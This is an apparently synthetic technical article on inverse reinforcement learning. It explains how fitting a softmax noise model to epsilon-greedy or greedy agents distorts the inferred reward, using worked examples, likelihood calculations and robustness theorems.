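# Epsilon-greedy and deterministic agents under softmax noise models: the misfit and its remedies

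## How a greedy agent picks actions and how an observer infers its goal

An observer using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that an agent is pursuing a goal and infers its reward function from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, liken this to revealed preference in economics. Inferring the wrong reward may not matter to people who only want to copy a skilled demonstrator, if the copy performs well, but it defeats the purpose for anyone who wants to know the agent's goal.

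Agents make mistakes, so the observer needs a noise model, which is an assumption about how actions depart from the best ones. The usual choice is the softmax (or Boltzmann) model, under which worse mistakes are less likely. Many artificial agents err differently. An agent trained with deep Q-learning typically takes the action with the highest estimated value but, with a small fixed probability, picks one uniformly at random, so harmless and disastrous mistakes are equally likely. Fitting softmax to such an agent is misspecification, a mismatch between the noise model and the process that produced the actions. The observer can keep softmax despite the mismatch, model the agent's actual rule, mix softmax with a small share of random picks, or bound the agent's total loss instead of modelling individual mistakes.

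### States, actions and values

Most work on IRL describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state and chooses an action, which brings a numerical reward and leads, perhaps with some randomness, to a new state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

Take a small maze with a row of five cells and a starting cell S below the middle one:

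```
L  .  M  .  R
      S
```

The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Suppose the goal is R. The move that enters R earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other move earns 0, and γ = 0.9. From M, a step right leaves one more move, so the reward is discounted once and is worth 0.9. A step up hits the wall and leaves two more moves, so it is worth 0.9² = 0.81. A step left or down leaves three more moves and is worth 0.9³ = 0.729.

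These numbers are action values. The action value Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and Q* is that value when all later actions are optimal. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and another action in the same state. At M, it is 0.09 for bumping into the wall and 0.171 for walking the wrong way. Q* depends on the reward function, so moving the goal from R to L swaps the values of left and right at M.

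Q* satisfies the Bellman equation, which ties the value of an action to the values available one step later:

Q*(s,a) = E[ r + γ · max over a′ of Q*(s′,a′) ]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, and E the average over whatever is random in the environment. A greedy (or argmax) policy always takes the action with the highest value, and greedy play on Q* is optimal. It is also deterministic, except where two actions tie exactly. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put this as a puzzle for anyone fitting such models to data: theory prescribes one action per state, and observed behaviour nearly always looks mixed.

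### How a deep Q-network learns and acts

One can work out Q* by hand for the maze, but a video game has far too many states for that, so a deep Q-network (DQN) approximates Q* with a neural network. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method on seven Atari games. The network takes in the last four screen frames and outputs its current estimate of the value of each legal action. The games had between 4 and 18 legal actions.

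After every move, the program stores the state, action, reward and next state in a large memory. It then draws a random batch of stored moves and computes a target for each, r + γ · max Q(s′,a′), which is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with the network's own estimates in place of Q*. A gradient step shifts the network's output for the stored action towards the target. The target uses the highest estimated value in the next state, whatever the agent did there, so the values estimate what greedy play would earn even though the agent still makes random moves while gathering data.

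It has to make some, because an agent that always followed its early, poor estimates would never find out what the other actions lead to. Mnih and colleagues used an epsilon-greedy policy, which is greedy with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random. The number ε is the exploration rate, and they lowered it from 1 to 0.1 early in training. Since the random pick can land on the best action too, the probabilities, which *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes out in full, are

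- 1 − ε + ε/|A| for the action with the highest value,
- ε/|A| for every other action,

where |A| is the number of actions. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the best action has probability 0.925 and each of the others 0.025. With Atari's full set of 18, the figures are about 0.906 and 0.0056. Nothing in the formula depends on how bad the other actions are.

Definitions of epsilon-greedy differ slightly, so an observer who wants exact probabilities has to check which one the programmer used. Rawat and Rust describe a version in which the random pick falls only on suboptimal actions, so the best action has probability exactly 1 − ε. *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* (2025) calls this version ζ-greedy and points out that at a rate of 1 it never takes the best action, while the ordinary rule picks uniformly at random. The difference hardly matters at small rates.

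With ε at zero the agent is greedy. It always takes the action with the highest value according to its network's estimates, so it does the same thing every time it meets the same input. Where those estimates rank the actions wrongly, it makes the same mistake every time. During training, Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1, so an observer who inferred this agent's goal without error would still not have recovered the score of the game.

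### Inferring the goal

Bayesian inference suits the observer's problem because actions seldom settle it. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brought the approach to IRL in 2007, arguing that a typical problem holds too little information to single out one reward function and that the honest answer is a probability distribution over many. The observer starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward before seeing any behaviour. The likelihood is the probability that the noise model gives to the observed actions if a given reward were the true one. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the results sum to one yields the posterior, the observer's probabilities after seeing the actions:

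posterior(reward) ∝ likelihood(actions, given the reward) × prior(reward)

If the agent's policy does not change over time, the likelihood of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its actions. This product gets very small, so people usually work with its logarithm, in nats if the logarithm is natural.

The prior can encode what the observer already knows about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that favours rewards near zero for worlds where most states are neutral, and one that favours rewards at the extremes for planning problems with a few goal states. The likelihood takes the most computation, because every candidate reward has its own Q* and the observer must in principle solve a planning problem for each.

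The likelihood is also where the noise model enters, and Skalse and Abate count three standard assumptions.

The oldest assumption is exact optimality, meaning that the agent always takes a best action. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They found the set too large to single out one reward, since it even includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. They proposed heuristics that prefer rewards under which the observed policy is clearly better than the alternatives. Ramachandran and Amir later showed that, when the observer knows the expert's optimal policy completely, this amounts to picking the most probable reward in their own model under one particular prior.

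Softmax is their replacement for perfection. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ*(s,a)):

P(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / (sum over all actions a′ of exp(βQ*(s,a′)))

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly choices follow value. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β goes to infinity it becomes greedy. Ramachandran and Amir gave the modest justification that a higher Q* should make an action more likely, and that the exponential form ensures this and "is easy to reason with".

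Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used the same choice rule to model how people infer each other's goals. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through a maze towards one of three marked places and rated, at pauses along the way, where it was heading. Bayesian inference with a softmax likelihood matched the ratings closely, and the version that let the goal change midway matched them best. The result concerns the observers' judgments. The experimenters laid out the dot's paths themselves, so the experiment gives no evidence that any agent's mistakes follow softmax.

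The remaining assumption, maximum causal entropy, comes from *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) and Ziebart's doctoral thesis of the same year, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. The thesis used it to model taxi drivers' routes, among other things. Like softmax over Q*, it makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of a value. The values in softmax over Q* are those of an agent that acts optimally after the current action. Maximum causal entropy replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smoothed maximum at every later step, so its values account for the agent's future randomness.

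### One update, three moves

In the maze, suppose the observer gives L and R a prior probability of one half each and uses softmax with β = 10. The agent starts at S, moves up to M, then right, then left back to M.

| Observed move | Probability if the goal is L | Probability if the goal is R | Posterior for R afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, from S | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Right, from M | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
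| Left, from the cell between M and R | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.48 |

The move up is on the way to both goals, so it gives the observer no information about which one the agent has. The step right is the best action if the goal is R and a poor one if it is L, so the posterior for R rises to 0.85. The agent then turns round, which brings the posterior back near even odds, with log-likelihoods of −3.87 nats for L and −3.95 nats for R.

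Whichever goal is the true one, the agent has made exactly one mistake. If it wanted L, it lost 0.171 in value by stepping right from M. If it wanted R, it lost 0.19 by turning back one step short of the goal. The inference depends on how likely the noise model makes each mistake. Softmax makes the larger mistake a little less likely, so R ends up slightly less probable than L. The epsilon-greedy likelihood is (1 − ε + ε/4)² × ε/4 for either goal, so the posterior is exactly one half. Exact optimality gives both goals a likelihood of zero, so the posterior is undefined. Softmax and epsilon-greedy almost agree here because the two losses are nearly equal, but they can disagree when one mistake is trivial and the other is severe.

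### Why the choice matters for trained agents

Softmax remains the default noise model. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) extend Bayesian IRL to raw pixels for the first time, with two Atari games among their tests. Their likelihood is "the standard Boltzmann rationality model", for which they cite Ramachandran and Amir. Rawat and Rust note in their survey that econometricians call the same formula the multinomial logit.

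Economists derive the softmax formula by assuming that a person always picks the best option, but that some of what makes it best is visible only to that person. If those hidden influences follow the extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the person's choices look like softmax to an outsider. This account is reasonable for a commuter choosing a route, but it does not fit the random moves of an epsilon-greedy agent, which a random number generator picks without using the actions' values.

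Ramachandran and Amir seem to have noticed the difficulty. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise its reward, which rules out, for example, an expert "using an epsilon greedy policy to explore". They also allow that the expert might have learned its policy by reinforcement learning. The two remarks are consistent if the agent stops exploring after training, but the resulting greedy agent matches softmax over Q* only if its values rank the actions correctly and β is infinite. One of the two kinds of simulated expert in their own experiments maximised its reward over a limited number of steps ahead, which is not softmax either. Their method still performed much better than Ng and Russell's on those experts, so a wrong noise model need not ruin the inference.

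An observer of people has to guess at the noise because nobody has written down the rule by which people act, but a trained agent's rule is usually written down. For example, the published code of *CoupVisor* (2026), a trained game-playing agent, has a setting with two modes. In one mode, the program draws a random number, compares it with ε, and records a probability of 1 − ε + ε/|A| for the greedy action and ε/|A| for each other action. In the other, it divides the learned values by a temperature and samples from the softmax. An observer who can read the code and the setting knows which noise model matches the action rule, and sometimes that model is softmax.

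More often it probably will not. *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* calls epsilon-greedy the most common form of policy and Boltzmann policies widely used but less so, though only in passing and without a count. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still teaches the DQN with epsilon-greedy exploration. An observer of another company's agent may have no access to its code and have to guess how it picks actions. Even with the code, the observer knows only how the agent turns its values into actions. Those values are the network's estimates, which differ from the Q* that the observer computes for a candidate goal.

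## Where softmax and epsilon-greedy probabilities part

Softmax makes worse mistakes less likely, while epsilon-greedy makes all mistakes equally likely, so an observer who models an epsilon-greedy agent as softmax will misjudge how much the agent has at stake. The size of the error follows from simple arithmetic, which supporters of all four responses to the mismatch can accept, though they disagree about how much the error matters.

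### Reading values off probabilities

Under softmax, the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values, because the sum in the denominator cancels. Taking logarithms gives a formula that turns probabilities back into values:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = (1/β) ln[ π(a|s) / π(b|s) ]

where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. If β = 1 and the agent picks a twice as often as b, then a is worth ln 2, or about 0.69, more than b.

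If the agent is really epsilon-greedy, with four actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the best action with probability 0.925 and each other action with probability 0.025. The ratio is 37, so the formula infers that the best action is better than every other by ln 37 / β = 3.61/β. With 18 actions and ε = 0.05, the ratio is 343 and the inferred gap is 5.84/β. These gaps are the same in every state. At the middle cell of the maze, bumping into the wall is really 0.09 worse than the best action and walking the wrong way is 0.171 worse, but the formula gives 3.61/β for both, and would give the same for walking into a pit. Any two actions that are not the best have equal probabilities, so the inferred gap between them is zero, however much their true values differ.

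The estimate depends on the exploration rate and the number of actions, not on the stakes. With four actions, halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the inferred gap from 3.61 to 4.34, as if an agent that explores less cared more about its goal. At ε = 0.1, an agent with 18 actions seems to have about 40% more at stake in each decision than an agent with four.

In a single environment, softmax can fit an epsilon-greedy agent perfectly, so the fit may not reveal the observer's mistake. Skalse and Abate point out that any policy that gives every action a positive probability is the softmax of some set of action values, and that any set of action values comes from some reward function. For the four-action agent, one such reward is 0 for the action the agent's greedy rule picks and −3.61/β for any other. A softmax agent with this reward would behave exactly like the epsilon-greedy one. But the reward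 only favors copying the agent, so it would be of no use for predicting what the agent does in a new maze.

Maximum causal entropy has the same problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward function that leads to a given policy under that model. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, give the set in a form that, in the notation used here, reads

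r(s,a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) + f(s) − γ E[ f(s′) ]

where f is any function of the state. The agent's behaviour enters only through the logarithm, which for an epsilon-greedy agent takes just two values.

Because f can be chosen freely, the behavior of one agent in one environment does not determine the reward. Cao and colleagues showed that the behavior of two agents does, if they share a reward but have different discount factors or act in sufficiently different environments. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this into a condition that can be checked by computing the rank of a matrix, and recovered the reward of simulated agents on a 100-cell grid up to an added constant.

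The agents Rolland and colleagues studied did maximise reward plus entropy. If an observer applies the method to two epsilon-greedy agents that have the same ε and the same greedy action in every state, the two sets of log-probabilities are identical. Only a constant f then solves the equations, and the method returns the two-valued copy-the-agent reward as the unique answer. Rolland and colleagues say in an appendix that epsilon-greedy and greedy agents "would not fit this setting", because these agents' policies reveal which action has the highest value but not by how much.

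The formula does still pick out the best action in each state correctly, and the case for keeping softmax rests largely on that.

### The price of one random move

The inversion formula requires exact probabilities. An observer with a limited record instead scores each candidate reward by its likelihood, and a single random move can badly distort those scores.

When one action is much worse than the best, its softmax probability is roughly exp(−β × gap). With β = 1 and a gap of 100, choosing that action lowers the log-likelihood of the true reward by about 100 nats. Under the epsilon-greedy likelihood with four actions and ε = 0.1, the same choice has probability 0.025 and lowers the log-likelihood by ln 40 = 3.69 nats, however large the gap is. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) uses a similarly flat likelihood, in which all the optimal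 actions in a state share one probability and all the suboptimal ones share another.

A robot walking along a ledge illustrates how a penalty of 100 nats affects an inference. At each step it can go forward, wait, go back or step off. Going forward is best, waiting or going back loses 1, and stepping off loses 100. Whenever the robot falls, someone puts it back. It is epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, so in 40 steps it will on average go forward 37 times and take each of the other three actions once. The example uses a record with exactly those counts.

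The observer considers three rewards, the first of which is the true one. The second rewards going forward but does not penalize falling, so stepping off loses only 1, the same as waiting. The third is zero everywhere, so the robot is indifferent to everything. The log-likelihoods, in nats, are as follows.

| Candidate reward | Softmax, β = 1 | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to go forward, minds falling (true) | −124.1 | −14.0 |
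| Wants to go forward, does not mind falling | −32.7 | −14.0 |
| Indifferent to everything | −55.5 | −55.5 |

Under softmax, the true reward ranks last of the three, below the reward that makes the robot indifferent. An observer that started with equal probabilities for all three would end up almost certain that the robot does not mind falling.

More data would make this worse. Each step on which the robot stays on the ledge favours the true reward over the second one, since a robot that did not mind falling would fall more often. But each such step adds only 0.19 nats of evidence for the true reward, while one fall adds 98.8 nats against it. It would take about 514 steps without a fall to make up for one fall, and the robot falls about once in 40 steps.

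The epsilon-greedy column also has a weakness. It easily rules out indifference, but the first two rewards tie exactly, because going forward is the best action under both and the likelihood depends only on which action is best. No record of this robot on this ledge could separate them. The tie is at least correct, since the robot's random number generator does produce falls and waits at the same rate. To learn whether the robot's reward penalizes falling, an observer has to watch it in a place where falling would be the quickest way forward.

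The size of the softmax error depends on β. At β = 0.01, the penalty for a fall would be a little over 2 nats. Mixing in a small share of uniform random picks would cap the penalty at any β. An observer who keeps plain softmax can estimate β from the record.

### Fitting one β to high and low stakes

Suppose an epsilon-greedy agent visits two states equally often and has two actions in each. The wrong action loses 1 in the first state and 100 in the second. With ε = 0.1, the agent picks at random 10% of the time and half of those picks are wrong, so it errs 5% of the time in both states. Assume also, in softmax's favor, that the observer knows the true values and estimates only β.

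At a gap of g, softmax predicts an error rate of 1/(1 + exp(βg)). The average log-likelihood for one visit to each state is

−0.05β(1 + 100) − ln(1 + exp(−β)) − ln(1 + exp(−100β))

The maximum-likelihood β is where the derivative is zero, which gives the equation

1/(1 + exp(β)) + 100/(1 + exp(100β)) = 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.05

The right side is the average value the agent loses over the two visits, and the left side is the loss that softmax predicts. The fit therefore matches the total loss, nearly all of which comes from errors in the high-stakes state. The solution is β ≈ 0.030.

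| | Gap of 1 | Gap of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual error rate | 5% | 5% |
| Error rate that softmax predicts at β = 0.030 | 49% | 4.6% |
| Best β for this state alone | 2.94 | 0.029 |

The fitted model does well in the high-stakes state but gives the actions in the other state nearly equal probabilities. No single β could do better in both, because the two states need values of β that differ by a factor of 100.

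As a result, the observer learns less about the reward from low-stakes choices. Suppose it does not know which of the two actions is better in the first state, and sees the agent choose one of them 95 times and the other five times. Under the epsilon-greedy likelihood, each choice adds ln 19 = 2.94 nats of evidence for the chosen action, so the net evidence from the 100 choices is 265 nats. Under the fitted softmax, each choice adds only 0.030 nats, and the net evidence is 2.7 nats, or odds of about 15 to 1. The observer still favors the right action, but the agent's strong and consistent preference gives it only moderate evidence.

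A low β also makes the inference sensitive to small errors in the model. With β = 0.030, an action has a probability of 50.8% when a gap of 1 favours it and 49.2% when the same gap is against it, so opposite preferences produce almost the same behaviour and a small error can hide the difference. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version of this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Under any noise model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, including softmax at a fixed β, some pairs of rewards give arbitrarily similar policies but rank policies in nearly opposite orders. This is a worst case over all rewards of a given size, and an observer who can rule out nearly indifferent agents in advance is in a better position.

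Fitting β does not make the true reward the best fit on the ledge either. When the observer chooses the best β for each candidate separately, the log-likelihood of the true reward improves from −124.1 to −46.9 nats, at a β of about 0.029, which is enough to beat indifference. But the reward under which the robot does not mind falling improves to −14.0 nats, at β = ln 37 = 3.61, and still fits better by 33 nats. It fits better because it makes all three mistakes equally bad, which is the only pattern of values that lets softmax reproduce equal error rates exactly. The inversion formula returned the same pattern.

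A large β gives almost no probability to a random move that loses a lot of value, but lowering β to allow for such moves makes the observer overestimate how often the agent will make mistakes when its options differ little in value.

### When some probabilities are zero

As β goes to infinity, the softmax model becomes a model of exact optimality. A single suboptimal action then gives the true reward a likelihood of zero, and no later evidence can raise it. On the ledge, the first wait, step back or fall rules out both rewards under which the robot wants to go forward. The reward under which it is indifferent remains possible, since every action is optimal under that reward. This fits a 2023 theorem of Skalse and Abate, which implies that the optimality model is not robust to any misspecification.

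A different problem arises when the observer assumes softmax but the agent never takes some action. The inversion formula then divides by zero, and the inferred gap is infinite. Theoretical work on the inverse problem usually excludes this case by assumption. The theorem that Rolland and colleagues start from requires every action to have positive probability. Belomestny and colleagues assume that every action probability in the policies they fit is at least α, and their bounds on the error in the recovered reward grow with ln(1/α). Such a minimum is reasonable for a softmax agent, because its action probabilities can't get arbitrarily close to zero if value differences between actions in the same state are bounded.

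Unlike a greedy agent, an epsilon-greedy agent takes every action with probability at least ε/|A|, but a limited record may not show this. With 18 actions and ε = 0.1, a given suboptimal action has a 57% chance of never occurring in 100 visits to a state, so on average about ten of the 17 suboptimal actions will be missing from the record.

Skalse and Abate expect that most sensible algorithms will treat an action with probability zero as if it had some small positive probability, and that their results would then mostly carry over. That seems right for identifying the best action. But the inferred size of the gap between actions depends on that small probability, which the observer chooses. With two actions, a stand-in probability of one in a thousand gives a gap of 6.9/β, and one in a million gives 13.8/β.

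### Records without mistakes

If an agent is fully greedy and ranks the actions correctly, every recorded action is the best one, and no finite β maximises the likelihood. Suppose a state has two actions whose values differ by 1, and the agent chooses the better one 20 times out of 20. The likelihood of these choices is 0.002 at β = 1, 0.87 at β = 5 and 0.999 at β = 10, and it keeps rising towards 1 as β increases.

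Fixing β does not help if the observer is also estimating the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every action value by ten, and softmax depends only on the product of β and the action values. A β of 10 with a gap of 1 between action values gives the same behaviour as a β of 1 with a gap of 10. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) states that choice data identify only the product of inverse temperature and reward scale. This is true whether or not the record contains mistakes, but with mistakes the product has a finite best value. Without them, the observer can always improve the fit by making the rewards larger.

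Statisticians know this problem from logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of measurements. With two actions, softmax is logistic regression in which the weighted sum is β times the difference in value. The problem occurs under perfect separation, when some weighted sum puts all the yes cases on one side of a line and all the no cases on the other. Doubling the weights then makes the predictions more confident without making any of them wrong. *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* recounts Albert and Anderson's proof that maximum likelihood gives finite weights if and only if there is no separation.

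Software will usually return an estimate anyway. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, on sample sizes in medical research, warns that the search may stop only because it has reached its iteration limit, and that estimates can vary considerably between programs because they use different stopping rules. If an observer fits softmax to a greedy agent and reports a β of 40, that value may mostly reflect when the program stopped.

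In medicine, separation often comes from small samples, and one remedy is to collect more cases until it disappears. *Bring More Data!—A Good Advice?* compared this remedy in simulations with Firth's correction, which adds a penalty to the likelihood and always gives finite estimates. Both worked adequately, but collecting more data was less efficient. More data would not help with a greedy agent, because a longer record of the same rule is just as separable. A penalty does make the estimate finite, as does a prior against very large rewards in Bayesian IRL, but the penalty or prior then determines the estimate's size.

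Separation also affects which reward the observer ends up with. Many different rewards make all the recorded actions best, and scaling any of them up takes the likelihood as close to 1 as one likes. If the observer fits by gradient descent with no penalty, the algorithm itself breaks the tie. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how for models that are linear in their parameters. After t steps the weights are approximately

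w(t) ≈ ŵ ln t

where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that puts every case at least 1 on the right side of the line. The weights grow without limit, and their direction settles on that of ŵ. The cases closest to the line determine that direction, because the gradient from all the others dies away faster.

For IRL, this applies when the action values are linear in the parameters the observer fits. The margin is then the smallest gap by which a recorded action beats its alternative, relative to the size of the parameters. Gradient descent drifts towards the reward that makes this smallest gap as large as possible, whether or not that matches the agent's real gaps.

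The two states with gaps of 1 and 100 show the effect if the agent is now fully greedy and the observer fits one free parameter for the gap in each state. The true parameters are (1, 100). The shortest vector that makes both gaps at least 1 is (1, 1), so gradient descent from zero raises both estimates equally. The observer again identifies the best actions but wrongly infers that the stakes are equal in both states. With fewer parameters than states, the states share parameters and the estimated gaps may differ, but close decisions still have the most influence.

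For almost all datasets, the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks only like 1/ln t, while the training loss falls like 1/t. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained an image classifier well past the point where it had stopped making errors on its training set. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the held-out loss, which is the average negative log-likelihood, more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18. As the weights grew, the remaining errors added more to the loss. An observer who fits softmax to an agent's long error-free record will likewise incur a large loss when the agent finally makes a mistake.

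When there are more than two options, Soudry and colleagues prove their result only for models that give each option its own weights, whereas an IRL model usually shares one set of reward weights across all actions. Q* is also linear in the reward only over ranges where the optimal policy stays the same. In their experiment, the Adam optimiser did not converge to the maximum-margin solution. However, *Position* (2026), an essay on research methods in machine learning, describes Lyu and Li's extension of the result to a class of deep networks. For a neural reward model, it is therefore safest to say that the choice of optimiser and the stopping time can influence the inferred reward, but the direction is uncertain.

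Maximising a margin is an old idea in IRL. Belomestny and colleagues describe Ng and Russell's 2000 method as choosing a reward by a maximum-margin criterion. Ng and Russell chose that criterion explicitly, but an observer who runs gradient descent on a softmax likelihood may not notice that they have chosen one.

### The axioms that single out softmax

Softmax has a better justification than convenience, and it helps to see exactly which part of it an epsilon-greedy agent violates. Pitis derives the formula from conditions on how a rational agent should choose when it chooses at random. Two of them concern the policy:

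- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values, and so not on what other actions are available.
- Monotonicity: if one action has a higher value than another, it has a higher probability.

With at least three actions, these two are enough for softmax. Let ψ(d) be the probability ratio of two actions whose values differ by d. For actions a, b and c, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c, so

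ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, so ψ(d) = exp(βd) for some positive β that the axioms don't determine. Pitis credits this step to the psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 work. The constraint requires a third action, so with only two actions, many other rules also satisfy both conditions.

The newer part of Pitis's argument applies versions of the same two conditions to the value of having a set of options. It also requires an action's probability to depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed. Together with standard assumptions about risk and consistency over time, these conditions lead to the smoothed maximum used in the maximum causal entropy model. The full theorem therefore supports softmax over those smoothed values, while the argument about ratios works for any set of action values, including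 Q*.

An example with three actions worth 10, 9 and 0 shows how epsilon-greedy differs from softmax. With ε = 0.1 and β = 1, we can compare their probabilities before and after the first action becomes unavailable.

| Value of the action | Softmax, all three | Softmax, first removed | Epsilon-greedy, all three | Epsilon-greedy, first removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.731 | – | 0.933 | – |
| 9 | 0.269 | 0.9999 | 0.033 | 0.95 |
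| 0 | 0.00003 | 0.0001 | 0.033 | 0.05 |
| Ratio of 9 to 0 | 8,103 | 8,103 | 1 | 19 |

When all three actions are available, epsilon-greedy violates monotonicity because it chooses the nearly perfect action and the worthless one equally often. It also violates IIA, because removing the best action raises the ratio of the other two actions' probabilities from 1 to 19 although their values have not changed. An observer who applied the inversion formula would conclude that these two actions were equally good before the removal and differed in value by 2.94 after it. Under softmax, the ratio is exp(9) in both cases.

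A fully greedy agent also fails, because it gives the actions worth 9 and 0 the same probability, zero, and monotonicity requires their probabilities to differ. Pitis notes that greedy choice satisfies the condition on lost value, except where actions tie, so monotonicity alone excludes it.

How much this should matter to an observer depends on the purpose of the axioms. Pitis offers them as advice to designers about how an agent should choose, and does not claim that existing agents follow them. He also gives a case in which designers should not want IIA. If a language model chooses among 11 equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other, softmax gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91% merely because there are ten of them. Epsilon-greedy exploration has a similar flaw, since adding duplicates of a disastrous action raises the chance of picking a disaster at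 random.

Pitis suggests a test based on the axioms, in which the observer fixes two actions and checks whether the logarithm of their probability ratio changes when other actions become available or unavailable. Under softmax, this log ratio stays constant. For an epsilon-greedy agent, it changes sharply when the best action is added or removed, provided that one of the two fixed actions is the best of the others. The observer can run the test without knowing the agent's values, but needs an environment where the available actions vary and enough visits to estimate some small probabilities.

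## The case for keeping the softmax model

A softmax observer misjudges how much the choice of action matters to an epsilon-greedy agent but still identifies the agent's best action in each state. This is enough for many purposes, because an observer who knows the best actions can predict what the agent will do in the same environment whenever it is not choosing at random. Skalse and Abate proved a general version of this in 2023, and their theorem is the best argument for keeping the softmax model.

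### When a wrong model still gives the right answer

Skalse and Abate treat a noise model as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. Softmax is one such function, f, and the agent's real action rule is another, g. If the true reward is R*, the observer sees the policy g(R*) and looks for a reward R′ that would have produced the same policy under softmax:

f(R′) = g(R*)

The model f is robust to g if, for any R*, every R′ that solves this equation is equivalent to R*. The definition also requires that f give an equivalent reward when there is no misspecification, and that f can produce every policy g can, so the equation always has a solution.

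Much depends on what counts as equivalent, and Skalse and Abate use two standards. Two rewards meet the weaker standard if they have the same optimal policies in the given environment. They meet the stricter one if they also rank all policies in the same order.

The theorem that favours softmax uses the weaker standard. Softmax, at any β, is robust to another action rule if and only if that rule gives every action a positive probability and satisfies

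argmax over a of π(a|s) = argmax over a of Q*(s,a)

in every state. In words, the most probable actions must be exactly the best ones. The proof is short. Softmax meets the condition itself, so the best actions under R′ are the most probable ones in the observed policy. The agent's rule meets it too, so the best actions under R* are also the most probable ones. The two rewards therefore have the same best actions, and hence the same optimal policies. How the remaining probability is spread over the other actions plays no part in the argument.

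Epsilon-greedy qualifies at every exploration rate strictly between 0 and 1. If K actions tie for best and share the greedy choice equally, each of them has probability (1 − ε)/K + ε/|A|, and every other action has ε/|A|. These probabilities are all positive if ε is above 0, and the best actions are the most likely if ε is below 1. At ε = 0.9 with four actions and a single best one, the best action has probability 0.325 and the others 0.225 each, and an observer with enough data still recovers the right optimal policies. Some definitions pick the random action only from the suboptimal ones, and in this example the best action then remains the most likely only if ε is below 0.75.

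The condition can fail when two actions are equally good. In an open room, an agent heading for the opposite corner usually has two equally good moves, say up and right. If its program always takes the first one on its list, up, then up alone has the highest probability, and the observer infers that up is strictly better than right. This error is fairly mild, since the inferred best action is still one of the true best actions, and a copy of the agent trained on the inferred reward would lose nothing in that room. A trained network behaves much like a program with a fixed rule, because its estimates for two equally good actions are almost never exactly equal.

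The condition also concerns Q*, not the network's estimates of it, so the theorem does not cover the agent in any state where the network ranks the wrong action first.

Exact optimality tolerates no misspecification, even by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate describe optimal behaviour by the set of best actions in each state. With four actions there are 15 possible sets per state, and each combination of sets across the states corresponds to exactly one class of rewards with the same optimal policies. If an action rule departs from exact optimality, then for some reward it must produce the behaviour that belongs to a different class, and the observer infers a reward from the wrong class. Softmax tolerates more misspecification because infinitely many policies share the same most probable actions, so a policy can change a good deal without misleading the observer about which actions are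 best.

The theorem concerns softmax over Q*. For an observer who assumes maximum causal entropy, Skalse and Abate found no condition simple enough to state as a theorem, but the epsilon-greedy case is easy to work out. Up to changes that preserve the optimal policies, this observer infers the reward (1/β) ln π(a|s). If every state has the same number of actions and a single best one, the best action always gets the highest available reward, so the inferred optimal policy is the agent's greedy policy. This can fail when the agent splits probability equally among tied best actions. With four actions and ε = 0.1, a single best action has probability 0.925 and reward −0.08/β, while each of two tied best actions has probability 0.475 and reward −0.74/β. The observer would wrongly infer that the agent prefers to avoid ties. For agents that split ties equally, only softmax over Q* has the theorem's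 guarantee.

### Short lists of goals

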